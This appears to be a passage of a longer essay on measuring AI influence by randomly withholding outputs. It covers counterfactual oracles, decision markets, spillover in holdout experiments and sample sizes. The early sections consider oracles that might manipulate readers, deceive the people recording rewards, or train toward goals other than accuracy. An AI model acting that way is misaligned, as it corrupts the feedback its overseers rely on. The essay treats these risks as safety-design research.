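Wei Dai, a writer on AI safety, argues that Christiano's proposal and the counterfactual oracle are the same thing. The title of his post, *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, is nearly the whole argument. An "erasure" simply means that the current episode has become a training episode. Christiano's version asks the oracle to predict a person's judgement instead of an event in the world. Dai breaks the design down into four parts:

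- Supervised training: the model learns from the distance between its output and a correct answer, or label, instead of from a reward for what its output brings about.
- Independent labelling: the output stays locked away until the label exists. People may look at the question in order to produce the label, but they must not see the model's answer.
- Online learning: training never stops, so the model can adapt as the world changes, though it may perform badly while it is adapting.
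- Random selection: a draw that the model can't predict decides which episodes to train on.

This form of the design needs no new kind of AI. An ordinary learning algorithm updates the model to reduce (F − o)² after each erased episode and leaves it unchanged after all others. Independent labelling is the step a hospital or company could most easily get wrong. Choosing cases at random does not help if the doctor sees the model's diagnosis before recording her own.

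Dai also criticises Armstrong and O'Rourke for calling their design safe without qualification. He thinks some dangers remain, such as a hostile party taking control of the future reward signal, or training that produces a model with a goal other than accuracy in the current episode.

### Whether the erasures have to be real

A good enough model might be able to predict what would happen if nobody read its answer, without anyone hiding real answers. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a design in which erasures happen only inside the world model the AI uses for planning. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes an AI that makes predictions and has no goals, likewise suggests asking for the probability of an event assuming that the AI's output has no influence on reality.

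The 2025 paper also identifies the weakness of this approach. If the imagined situation contradicts the AI's training data, its probability given that data is zero, and any answer to the question could appear valid. Random erasure avoids this by sometimes making the situation real. The question "What happens when nobody reads the answer?" then has a definite answer, and a model that gets it wrong loses reward. Christiano likewise wants real consultations because they give the predictor a concrete experiment to predict, though he thinks a more capable predictor might not need them.

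Real erasures also let people measure the AI's influence. In Armstrong's *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (2019), the oracle predicts the next item in a series of observations rather than maximising a reward, and a special symbol marks each erasure. The operator can ask for one prediction with the symbol and one without it, and the gap between them shows how much the prediction could change the outcome. For the company with an untouched profit of 6, the oracle would predict 6 with the symbol and 10.5 without it.

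The plan for an AI without goals has since become a design that avoids rewarding influence in another way. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training a predictor only on a fixed set of data. Developers would never use the effects of its published answers as a reward, and could not even choose between versions by comparing their errors after deployment. They could add observed effects to the data for a future training run, but only as ordinary observations.

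Bengio and colleagues deal with predictions that change outcomes by having the predictor treat a published answer as an outside intervention. It can then estimate what would follow from publishing any given answer, without gaining from the result. If the training works as intended, the predictor has no incentive to manipulate readers, and no answers need to be withheld at random.

However, it doesn't supply the missing outcomes. Once people consult such a predictor about most important questions, new data will contain few cases in which they had no prediction to read. Bengio and colleagues' design withholds only answers with a high predicted risk of harm, and those cases are unlikely to resemble the rest. Erasing a small random share of answers would supply the missing outcomes, and nothing in the design seems to rule this out.

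### From forecasts to recommendations

An adviser can help someone choose between several actions by forecasting the result of each, but that person will observe only the result of the action they take. Economists have worked out how this affects the adviser's incentives by studying *decision markets*, in which experts bet on what would follow from each possible action and the organiser uses their forecasts to choose one. Robin Hanson, who proposed these markets in 1999, suggested cancelling all bets on the actions not taken.

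*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows why this rewards lying. In its example, a company will invest in either solar or wind energy, whichever seems more likely to make a profit. A prediction market puts the chance of profit at two-thirds for solar and two-fifths for wind. The last expert to bet agrees about wind but believes solar's chance is only one-third. The market pays experts for improving its forecasts, as measured by a proper scoring rule.

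If the expert is honest, solar's forecast drops to one-third and the company invests in wind. The market cancels the bets on solar, and the expert earns nothing, because she hasn't improved the forecast for wind. But if she reports solar honestly and falsely claims that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar, the worse option, and she expects to earn 2/9 for correcting solar's forecast.

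The solution is to choose the action at random, with probabilities that can depend on the forecasts, and to divide each score by the probability of the action taken. If the company takes action a with probability d(a), and s is a proper scoring rule, the expert's score is

s(forecast for a, outcome) / d(a).

The probabilities cancel, as they do when an analyst reweights logged decisions. The expected score is therefore the sum of the expected scores for all the actions, as if the company had tried every one. In the example, an honest expert now scores 2/9, or about 0.22, on average. An expert who lies about wind still scores 0.22 for solar but loses 0.32 for the false wind forecast, for an expected score of about −0.10.

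No other scoring method can avoid the randomness. An earlier paper, *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011), proves that a market can make honesty the uniquely best strategy for every forecast only if every action has some chance of being taken. Suppose one action has no chance of being taken, and two experts disagree only about that action. Any given report has the same expected score for both experts, so the same report is best for both, but it can't be honest for both. The later paper shows that the same requirement applies, with rare exceptions, when there is only one expert, as is usual with an AI adviser.

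The company can give the best-looking action a probability as close to one as it likes, but the most it might have to pay grows without limit as the smallest probability approaches zero. If wind has a 99% chance and solar 1%, the company must multiply the score for solar by 100 whenever it invests in solar. Chen and colleagues also doubt that people would follow the rule. A manager choosing between two software developers would sometimes have to hire the one who looks slower, which they call "simply not credible behavior."

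Erasure could confine the random choices to a small share of decisions. In 1% of episodes, for example, the operator would hide the AI's forecasts, choose an action by lottery, and score only the forecast for that action, dividing the score by the action's probability in the lottery. In the other 99%, the operator could take the action with the best forecast, and the AI would receive no score. Every action would still have some chance of being chosen in a scored episode, and no forecast could affect that choice. With two actions and an even lottery, the operator would take the action with the worse forecast in 0.5% of all decisions. This would be tolerable for choosing a web page layout but much harder to defend in surgery.

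Chen and colleagues offer an alternative to the lottery, in which the company pays a single expert a share of the profit and asks only for a recommendation. The expert then wants the company to succeed, and the company can always follow the advice. This may work well with a human consultant, but with a powerful AI it brings back the original problem, because the AI's reward would depend on what happens after people read its advice. The AI could gain from anything that raised the recorded profit, including deceiving the people who record it.

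Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest a compromise for advice that is hard to judge on its own. A funder asks an oracle which project on a list of research projects is most likely to succeed. The funder supports the recommended project and another picked at random from the list, then rewards the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out than the random one. The random project gives the funder a baseline for comparison, even if the funder judges success entirely subjectively.

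People do read the oracle's answer in this scheme. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore propose it for a different design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, which can only choose from a short list of answers that its operators consider safe. A list of project names leaves little room for persuasion, but the recommendation could still influence the result. Good researchers might join a project because the oracle had picked it, and assessors might favour it for the same reason. The funder could reduce both effects by not telling the researchers or assessors which project the oracle recommended.

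## Whether withheld cases are free of the AI's influence

Every design that withholds outputs assumes *no interference*, which means that showing the output in one case does not affect the outcome in another. Withholding outputs at random does not make this assumption true. It can hide one woman's pre-eclampsia score from her doctor, but the doctor still remembers the scores of her earlier patients. Erasing an oracle's answer has the same limitation, because people have still read its earlier answers and perhaps those of other oracles.

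Suppose an operator shows the output in a share s of cases. Write Y(1, s) for the average outcome in those cases and Y(0, s) for the average outcome in withheld cases. An outcome completely free of the AI's influence would be Y(0, 0), which is what happens when nobody sees any outputs. A 5% holdout measures Y(0, 0.95) instead, and the difference between the two is *spillover*. The effect of giving everyone the AI therefore has two parts:

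Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0) = [Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1)] + [Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0)].

The first bracket is the direct effect of seeing the output, which an operator can estimate by comparing shown cases with withheld ones. The second is the spillover onto someone without the AI when everyone else has it, which that comparison misses. Operators keep holdouts small so that few people go without a useful output, but people in a small holdout are also the most exposed to spillover because nearly everyone around them has the AI.

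### Influence through other people's cases

Doctors can learn from a score and apply what they learned even when it is hidden. Suppose women with a certain combination of features have a 20% risk of pre-eclampsia without aspirin and an 8% risk with it. Before the score existed, doctors gave aspirin to a quarter of these women, so their risk under ordinary care was 17%. After seeing many of them get high scores, doctors give aspirin to three-quarters of them even when the score is hidden, and the risk in the holdout falls to 11%. The next score, fitted to the holdout, therefore rates these women as lower risk than before. If doctors then prescribe less aspirin, the risk goes back up. The holdout was meant to break this feedback loop, but the loop continues more slowly because doctors remember earlier scores.

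Spillover can also worsen outcomes in withheld cases. If alerts draw nurses to the patients with the highest scores, a patient whose alert is hidden may get less attention than she would on a ward with no AI. The holdout then overstates the risk patients would face without the AI, and makes the AI look more useful than it is.

Users of social platforms constantly influence each other. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) gives this as a core reason why randomised trials are of limited use for studying the effects of social media. *Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing* (2026) describes the problem at Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform where people send each other videos. Users with a new feature influence users without it, so comparing the two groups underestimates the feature's effect.

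For example, suppose people share ten videos a day without a new recommendation model. A user shares one more if she has the model, and another in reply if all her friends have it. If Kuaishou gives the model to a random half of its users, they share 11.5 videos a day and the others share 10.5. The difference is one video, although giving the model to everyone would add two. With a 5% holdout, the held-out users would share 10.95 videos, which includes nearly all of the spillover.

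In a long-running experiment described in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár et al., 2021), Twitter kept nearly two million daily active accounts on a reverse-chronological feed with no personalisation. The algorithm still ranked posts for almost everyone else, including people these users followed. What those people reposted or argued about depended partly on what the algorithm had shown them, and politicians could learn to write the kind of post it spread. The holdout is good enough for measuring whose posts the algorithm favours, which was the study's purpose, but it can't show what Twitter would be like without the algorithm.

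Some outcomes are properties of a whole network rather than of individual users. In *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026) point out that an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram found that a chronological feed reduced engagement without detectably changing polarisation, but could not have revealed a change in how the whole debate was organised. They fitted a six-parameter model to Italian political retweets from 2018 to 2022, then simulated switching a growing share of users to a chronological feed. They measured segregation by how far the audiences of politicians and news outlets split into separate groups, and found that it fell in every month when all users were switched. A few held-out users scattered across the network can't reveal what segregation would be under a different feed.

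The simulation is only moderately good evidence about real platforms. Its segregation figures correlated with the real ones at 0.61 and were usually too high. It also keeps the posts of politicians and news outlets fixed, so it leaves out any change in what they would write under a different feed.

Withholding a personalised feed raises a further problem, because the platform has to show something in its place. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) describes an experiment in India that replaced personalised feeds with random ones. The platform represents each user's tastes as a list of numbers, and the experiment gave treated users random numbers drawn from a region around the average for the control group, who kept their personalised feeds. Users whose tastes were already close to average therefore noticed little difference. The random feeds also depended on the tastes of the control group,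 whom the algorithm was still influencing.

### Workers who turn to another AI

A person who can't use one AI may use another. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports on a six-month trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into programs for email, documents and video meetings. The 66 large firms in the trial gave Copilot to a random half of 7,137 workers. ChatGPT had been public for nearly a year when the trial began, and workers in both groups may have used it. Some workers in the control group also obtained Copilot licences.

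Workers assigned to Copilot spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email, from an average of 11.7. But many of them hardly used it, so Dillon and colleagues also estimate the effect of using it in at least half of the weeks. They divide the 1.3 hours by the increase in the share of regular users that assignment caused. The result is a reduction of 3.6 hours a week, which implies that assignment raised that share by about 36 percentage points.

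This calculation allows for control workers who obtained Copilot, because Microsoft recorded who used it, but not for the use of ChatGPT, which the data don't cover. The trial therefore measured what Copilot added to whatever AI the workers already had, and Copilot's effect compared with no AI at all may have been larger.

Whether it matters that people use another AI in withheld cases depends on the operator's purpose. If a doctor whose sepsis alert is hidden asks a chatbot instead, her patient's outcome is still a fair sample of care without the alert, and the hospital can use it to refit the alert, unless the chatbot runs on the same model or has learned from the hospital's alerts. But the outcome doesn't show how patients would do without any AI, and fewer withheld cases will show that as people use more AI tools.

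Copilot could also have affected control workers through their colleagues, who might send them emails or meeting summaries it had written. The median worker had just one close coworker with a licence, or 11.9% of the team. Dillon and colleagues compared workers above and below that median and found similar effects on email of 1.4 and 1.2 hours a week.

That is weak evidence against spillover. Even in the teams above the median, only 37% of close coworkers had Copilot on average. A 5% holdout in a firm where everyone else had Copilot would be much more exposed to spillover. More importantly, each estimate compares workers with and without Copilot in similar teams, so a benefit that reached both groups equally would cancel out.

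### Never having had the AI and losing it today

Withholding an output from someone who is used to it may not undo its past influence. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment that randomly assigned American users of X, formerly Twitter, to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks. Users could already choose between the two, and 76% had been using the algorithmic feed, so the experiment switched the algorithm on for some people and off for others. In all, 4,965 people completed it.

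Switching the algorithm on moved users' opinions in a conservative direction. They became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president. Switching it off had no significant effect on either measure.

Gauthier and colleagues trace this partly to the accounts people follow. Users whose algorithm was switched on began following more accounts run by conservative activists. Even in these users' chronological feeds, the share of posts from conservative accounts was then 9 percentage points higher than in those of users who had never been switched. Users whose algorithm was switched off kept following the same accounts. If X had tested its algorithm by switching it off for a random group of current users, it would have concluded that the algorithm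 had no political effect.

Users had chosen their original feeds, so the two groups were not formed at random. Those on the chronological feed were slightly older and better educated, for instance. The asymmetry remained after the researchers adjusted for such differences, but they accept that unrecorded traits, such as a desire for control, could explain some of it. The algorithmic feed was also the default, so some users who had switched to the chronological feed had probably seen the algorithmic one before.

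People who have never had an AI show what would have happened without it, which an operator needs to know to judge whether introducing it was a good idea. Withholding the AI from people who are used to it shows what would happen if it were switched off now, which is useful for deciding whether to keep it or for planning for an outage.

In a hospital, a held-out woman may never have had a pre-eclampsia score, even though her doctor has relied on scores for years. The doctor's past reliance is acceptable, and perhaps even desirable, for refitting the score, since the next score should describe the risk women face under today's doctors when nobody acts on the score. But it is misleading for judging how much the score helps. If relying on scores has made doctors worse at spotting danger by themselves, hiding the score does more harm than it would have done at the start, and some of the score's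 apparent benefit comes from making up for a weakness it caused.

### Developers who would not work without AI

People may also refuse to go without the AI. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had this problem when it tried to measure how much AI speeds up programming. In its first experiment, from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). METR began a larger experiment that August, and Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they don't trust its results.

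The second experiment covered more than 800 tasks in 143 software projects and had 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. Developers described each task before a random draw decided whether they could use AI for it, then recorded how long it took. AI reduced the time by an estimated 18% for the ten returning developers, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase, and by an estimated 4% for the 47 new ones, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

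METR thinks these figures probably understate the speed-up. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

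Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI saves 5% of the time on 70 of them and 50% on the other 30, for an average of 18.5%. If she leaves those 30 out of the experiment, even a perfectly run experiment will measure a saving of only 5%, because randomization makes the comparison fair only for the tasks she submits.

Some developers also failed to finish tasks after learning that they couldn't use AI, and one of them finished none. This is a worse problem because it happens after the draw, so the finished tasks in the two groups are no longer comparable. If people mainly abandon the tasks that are slowest without AI, the remaining ones make working without AI look faster than it is.

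METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably contributed to the refusals. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken, and some developers said the quality of their finished work differed between the two conditions. METR therefore considers its data very weak evidence for the size of the speed-up, although it believes from talking to developers that AI helped them more in early 2026 than a year earlier.

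METR's explanation depends on developers knowing which tasks AI would speed up most. They may not, since in the first experiment they overestimated its effect by about 40 percentage points. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous blogger, provides a partial check. The speed-up was 6% overall, 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. So the predictions seem to have been somewhat informative, though the gains were modest even on the tasks with the highest predicted savings. TFD gets a speed-up of 20% by assuming that half of the tasks and developers were missing, and that the missing ones were near the top of the observed range. TFD chose assumptions that favour a high figure and doesn't offer it as a best guess.

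METR has since relied more on methods that don't take AI away from anyone. In its *Notes*, METR tried to estimate productivity gains from 5,305 transcripts of its own staff's sessions with a coding agent. In early 2026 it also surveyed 349 technical workers, who reported a median threefold increase in speed and a 1.4- to 2-fold increase in the value of their work. METR warns that such answers may be far from the truth.

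In November 2026 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based on internal data, surveys and interviews at the AI company. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its previous pace, but Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning.

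The latest experiment uses randomisation again, but every participant gets AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. Each got either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 at random. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. METR set the task, so participants could not hold any tasks back, and nobody had to work without AI. But the result measures only the difference between two models. An operator who showed held-out users an older version of its AI, instead of nothing, would have the same limitation, and the older version would still influence those users' outcomes.

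### Ways to reduce the influence, and what they cost

**Randomising wards, teams or regions.** A hospital can withhold the output for every patient on a ward, so that the doctors there stop seeing it. Kuaishou similarly groups users who share videos with each other, then assigns each whole group either to use the model or to be held out. Suppose 80% of the sharing that affects a user happens within their group. In the earlier example, with 95% of the other groups using the model, held-out users would share 10.19 videos a day instead of 10.95, much closer to the figure of 10 without the model's influence.

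The groups are never completely separate, since doctors change wards and people have friends in other regions. Finding good groups also requires detailed data on who influences whom. Estimates become less precise because there are fewer independent units. And when a ward gets no warnings, nobody nearby can see them.

An operator with many groups could also randomly vary the share of people who get the AI, from none in some regions to nearly all in others. If outcomes for people without the AI change with that share, there is spillover, and the regions with no AI show what outcomes are without spillover. In the Copilot trial, the share of coworkers with a licence also varied, but not at random, so it could have reflected other differences between teams. The drawback of this design is that many more people go without the AI.

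**Alternating periods.** The hospital can instead randomly choose weeks in which everyone sees the output and weeks in which no one does. Patients who are on the ward at the same time are then all treated with the AI's output or all without it, and each ward serves as its own comparison. But doctors still remember what they learned the week before. Discarding the first days after each switch helps if the influence fades quickly. In the experiment on X, however, seven weeks without the algorithm did not noticeably change users' opinions, which suggests that the influence sometimes lasts. Longer periods allow more time for forgetting, but they leave fewer periods to compare, and these are more likely to differ because of the season or a new treatment. People who control their own schedules can also postpone work. A developer who knows that AI will be back on Monday may leave the hardest task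 until then.

**Concealing which cases are withheld.** A doctor who knows that a score is hidden may examine the patient more carefully than usual, or look for the score elsewhere. Concealing that a score is missing prevents this, but it creates a different problem if the system only shows alerts for high-risk patients. Suppose it flags 20% of patients and hides 5% of those alerts. Of every 81 patients without a visible alert, 80 were never flagged and one has a hidden alert. A doctor who sees no alert will reasonably assume that the patient is at low risk and may do less than she would without any AI, so this false reassurance can affect the patient's outcome.

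The alternative is to choose cases at random from all patients, whether or not the AI flagged them, and mark those cases as withheld. The doctor then can't infer a patient's risk from the mark, but may still respond to it by taking extra care. Withholding can't be concealed from someone who uses the AI directly, as a programmer does.

METR required developers to describe each task before the draw. This stopped them from choosing tasks to suit the assigned condition, but they knew a draw was coming and kept tasks back. The draw has to cover a list that participants can't edit, such as every open request in a software project, and the analyst has to count every drawn case in its assigned group, including unfinished ones. Setting the task, as METR's latest pilot does, also works, but one artificial task may not resemble people's normal work. METR is also considering shorter experiments with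 higher pay to make people more willing to comply, which could become expensive. The median worker in its survey said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month, though METR thinks this figure is unreliable. It suggests taking access away at random in a future survey, so that people have a reason to answer seriously.

Hospitals have an advantage here, because patients arrive whether or not a doctor wants to treat them without a score. A hospital could also ask the doctor to record her treatment plan for every patient before the draw decides whether she sees the score. She wouldn't know which scores would be withheld, so she couldn't take extra care in those cases alone. Recording the plans would give her some extra work, and she might put less thought into a plan she expects to revise. Her plans could also still reflect what she has learned from earlier scores, and that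 effect could be seen only by looking at a ward that has gone without scores for long enough.

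## How many cases must be withheld

A hospital that withheld only a hundred scores would learn very little, even if the AI had no influence on those cases. It needs enough cases to tell the effect of the scores from chance, and for rare outcomes it can need tens of thousands.

### Measuring a small effect

Suppose 2.0% of patients have a dangerous event when their doctors see no warning, and 1.8% have it when their doctors do. A hospital withholds warnings for a random half of its patients and compares the two rates. With n patients in each group and a variance of σ² in individual outcomes, the difference between the rates has a variance of 2σ²/n. The usual aim is 80% *power*, which means an 80% chance that a real effect of size δ will be statistically significant at the 5% level. For this, δ has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors, so

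n = 2 × 2.8² × σ²/δ² ≈ 16σ²/δ².

The variance of a yes-or-no outcome with rate p is p(1 − p), which here is 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196. The effect is 0.002, so the hospital needs

n = 16 × 0.0196 / 0.002² = 78,400

patients in each group, or 156,800 in all.

Few hospitals would withhold a useful warning from half of their patients. If the warning is withheld from a share h of N patients, the variance of the difference between the groups is σ²/[N h(1 − h)]. To match the precision of the two equal groups, N h(1 − h) must equal 39,200. With a 5% holdout, N is 39,200/(0.05 × 0.95), or about 825,000 patients, of whom about 41,000 don't get the warning. The last column of the table assumes 80,000 patients a year, the annual number of pregnancies in the ASPRE calculation.

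| Share held out | Total patients | Patients without warnings | Years needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 156,800 | 78,400 | 2 |
| 20% | 245,000 | 49,000 | 3 |
| 5% | 825,000 | 41,000 | 10 |
| 1% | 3,960,000 | 39,600 | 50 |

With a smaller holdout, fewer patients go without warnings, but the answer takes longer. Reducing the share from 20% to 5% spares about 8,000 patients and adds seven years. Reducing it further spares few more, because at least 39,200 patients must go without warnings however small the share is. A slow answer may be acceptable if the hospital already has good reason to think the warnings help. But if the warnings do harm, a 5% holdout means that 95% of patients will get them for a decade before the hospital can be reasonably sure, and by then it will probably be using a different model.

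Studying rarer events requires larger samples. *Variance and significance in large-scale online services* (Unofficial Google Data Science, 2016) explains that the required sample size grows with the square of the ratio of the standard deviation to the mean. To detect a 10% relative fall in an event's rate, each group needs 6,400 patients if the event happens to 20% of them, 78,400 if it happens to 2%, and about 800,000 if it happens to 0.2%.

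Even large studies can be too small for the outcomes that matter most. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers nearly 40,000 visits to Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Penda gave a random half of the clinicians at each clinic AI Consult, a tool that uses a language model to check their notes and decisions for mistakes. In follow-up calls eight days later, 3.8% of the AI group's patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other group's. The difference was not statistically significant. The groups had about 7,900 and 7,300 respondents, but by the rule each needed about 26,000. The study had roughly a one in three chance of detecting a difference that small, so its result is weak evidence for or against a benefit.

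Even that calculation gives too small a number, because it treats patients' outcomes as independent. Penda randomised clinicians, and patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes. If each clinician sees m patients, and the outcomes of any two of them have a correlation of r, the required sample grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r. Penda's clinicians had about 400 visits each, and with m = 400, a correlation of only 0.01 makes the required sample about five times as large. A hospital that randomises whole wards to limit spillover also needs a larger sample for this reason.

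### Outputs that change few decisions

Many outputs make no difference, because the doctor would have done the same thing anyway. Including those cases dilutes the average effect. *Seven Rules of Thumb for Web Site Experimenters* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a 10% improvement for 1% of a website's users, which is only about 0.1% overall.

Suppose the hospital's warnings change the treatment of one patient in ten, and lower the risk for those patients from 6% to 4%. The other patients have a risk of about 1.56% with or without warnings. The overall rate then falls from 2.0% to 1.8%, as before. The effect is two percentage points among the patients whose treatment changes, but only 0.2 points when averaged over everyone, and the unaffected patients add only noise to the comparison.

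If the hospital could compare only the patients for whom the warning mattered, it would need 16 × 0.06 × 0.94 / 0.02², or about 2,260, in each group. One patient in ten qualifies, so each group would have to draw from about 22,600 patients instead of 78,400, a reduction of about 3.5-fold. The reduction would be tenfold if the affected patients' outcomes were no more variable than everyone else's, but their higher risk makes their outcomes more variable. With a 5% holdout, the total falls from 825,000 patients to about 237,000, and the time falls from ten years to three. The number of patients who miss a warning that would have mattered falls from about 4,100 to 1,200.

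To make this comparison, the hospital has to run the AI on withheld cases too and log its output. The log can show, for instance, which patients would have triggered an alert, though not exactly whose treatment would have changed. The hospital then compares patients with a visible alert to patients with a hidden one. It must select patients the same way in both groups, using only information that the AI's output can't have changed. It can't select patients whose doctors acted on an alert, because doctors in the holdout see no alerts.

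Penda kept such a log by running AI Consult in "shadow mode" for clinicians without access. Across all visits, the AI group made 16.0% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 6.9% to 24.2%). In visits where the tool raised at least one red alert (its most serious kind) about the diagnosis, the reduction was 31.5% (14.0% to 45.5%).

The larger figure is harder to trust. During the study, the share of visits in which the tool's first response in any category was red fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group, but stayed at 45% to 50% in the other group. Korom and colleagues think the clinicians had learned to avoid common mistakes before any alert appeared. If so, the AI group's visits with red alerts no longer included the most easily avoided mistakes, so they were no longer comparable with the other group's. Selecting visits by the patient's age and vital signs would be safer, but would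 identify the relevant visits less precisely.

Without a log, an operator cannot make the more precise comparison afterwards. *Zero to Hero* (2021) studies this situation in online experiments and describes a method meant to recover some of the lost precision, using the fact that a change can't affect people who never encounter it.

### Ghost ads

This method is best established in online advertising. To show an advertiser how many customers would have bought something without seeing its ad, the ad platform withholds the ad from a random group. But most people in that group would not have seen the ad anyway. The share who would have seen it can be 3% or less (Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer, *Ghost Ads*, 2016).

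The older solution was to show the control group a charity's ad and compare the people who saw it with the people who saw the advertiser's ad. Somebody has to pay for the charity's ads, and the method fails on platforms that learn which users respond to which ads. If the advertiser sells expensive shoes and the charity rescues sea turtles, the platform will soon show the two ads to different kinds of people.

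With ghost ads, people in the control group see whatever ad would normally replace the withheld one. The platform also runs a simulated auction that includes the withheld ad, and logs a "ghost ad" whenever that ad would have won. The advertiser then compares people who saw its ad with people in the control group who would have seen it.

Google's platform could not implement this directly, because websites sometimes reject an ad after it has won the auction. Johnson and colleagues therefore ran the simulated auction for both groups before the real one, and compared everyone whom the simulation predicted would see the ad. They warn against comparing people who saw the ad with people who were only predicted to see it, because prediction errors would then affect only one group.

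They tested the method on a sports retailer's campaign aimed at people who had recently visited its website. Over two weeks, the comparison covered 566,377 people, 30% of them in the control group. The ads raised visits to the site by 17% and sales by 11%. Analyzing everyone eligible gave estimates with 5.9 to 16.4 times the variance, so the same precision would have required roughly 6 to 16 times as many people. The comparison was more precise partly because it ignored purchases made before a person's first real or ghost ad, which the campaign could not have caused.

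Only the first ad is comparable between the groups. After that, the ads change what people do, which changes the ads they get. For example, this retailer's campaign stopped showing ads to anyone who had bought something. A hospital has the same problem if an early alert changes a patient's treatment and prevents later alerts. It should select patients by their first alert, whether shown or withheld, then count everything that happens to them afterwards.

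*Inefficiencies in Digital Advertising Markets* (2019) reports that ghost ads cut the cost of Google's experiments by an order of magnitude. Facebook also withheld ads at random, but *Close Enough?* (2022) notes that it compared all eligible users. Even with ghost ads, the experiments are large. The 432 experiments that Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer (2017) analyse in *The Online Display Ad Effectiveness Funnel & Carryover* had an average of 4 million users each.

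### Cases with very large weights

If Stripe lets through only one in 1,000 of the most suspicious payments, each has a weight of 1,000, and the log holds less information than its length suggests. The *effective sample size* is roughly the number of equally weighted cases that would give the same precision:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

Suppose a log holds 9,999 payments with a weight of 1 and one payment with a weight of 1,000. The total weight is 10,999 and the sum of the squared weights is 1,009,999, so the effective sample size is about 120. If 200 of the payments with a weight of 1 are fraudulent, the estimated fraud rate is 10.9% if the payment with a weight of 1,000 is also fraudulent and 1.8% if it isn't.

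A common remedy is *clipping*, which means reducing every weight above some cap to the cap. With a cap of 50, the effective sample size rises to about 8,100, and the estimate is either 2.5% or 2.0%. Both values are much too low if the heavy payment stands for 1,000 payments of which 80% are fraudulent. The true rate is then 1,000/10,999, or 9.1%, while the clipped estimate averages 2.4%. Clipping makes the estimate steadier by mostly ignoring the payments that matter most, and the effective sample size does not measure the resulting bias.

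The operator could detect the problem with a bound like that of Bottou and colleagues. The missing weight is 950 out of 10,999, so the clipped estimate could be up to 8.6 percentage points too low. A minimum propensity of 2% would make clipping unnecessary, but the operator would have to let through more cases of probable fraud.

### Using data from before the draw

Much of the variation in outcomes has nothing to do with the AI. Some customers buy a lot every month, and a random draw may put slightly more of them in one group. An analyst can correct for this with any measurement X taken before the draw, such as each customer's earlier purchases, by replacing the outcome Y with

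Y − θ(X − X̄), where θ = Cov(X, Y)/Var(X).

If ρ is the correlation between X and Y, the variance falls from σ² to (1 − ρ²)σ². The draw can't have affected X, so in a large sample the correction doesn't bias the comparison. Online companies call this method CUPED.

*AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (Arbour, Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2026) compares two adjustments on data from 5,000 users in a test of a new search ranking. Adjusting for users' earlier purchases or other "conversions" reduced the variance by 15.5%. Adjusting for a language model's prediction of the outcome reduced it by only 1.3%, and adjusting for both reduced it by 16.4%.

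The reduction is smaller for rare yes-or-no outcomes. Arbour and colleagues cite a comparison across 50 medical trials in which the median reduction was 13% for continuous outcomes and 5% for yes-or-no ones. In the hospital example, knowing which tenth of patients have a 6% risk would reduce the variance by less than 1%, because most of those patients still never have the event. Restricting the comparison to those patients, as described above, saves far more.

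Language models help most when the useful information is in text. Lowe, Sales and Gagnon-Bartsch (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials*, used a small OpenAI model to reanalyse three studies. When they prompted it to predict each outcome directly, it predicted that none of the 1,003 defendants in a study of reoffending would reoffend. They therefore gave it pairs of cases, had it choose which was more likely to have the outcome, and counted how often it chose each case.

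The best results came from a trial that made some scientific papers free to read and measured their citations. The model read the titles and abstracts and compared the papers on likely citations and ten other traits, such as writing quality. For papers in *Science*, the gain in precision was equivalent to adding nearly 50% more papers, and the gain was smaller for the other four journals. In a trial of an algebra course, the gain was equivalent to adding only 3% more students, because an earlier test already predicted their scores well. There was no gain in the study of reoffending.

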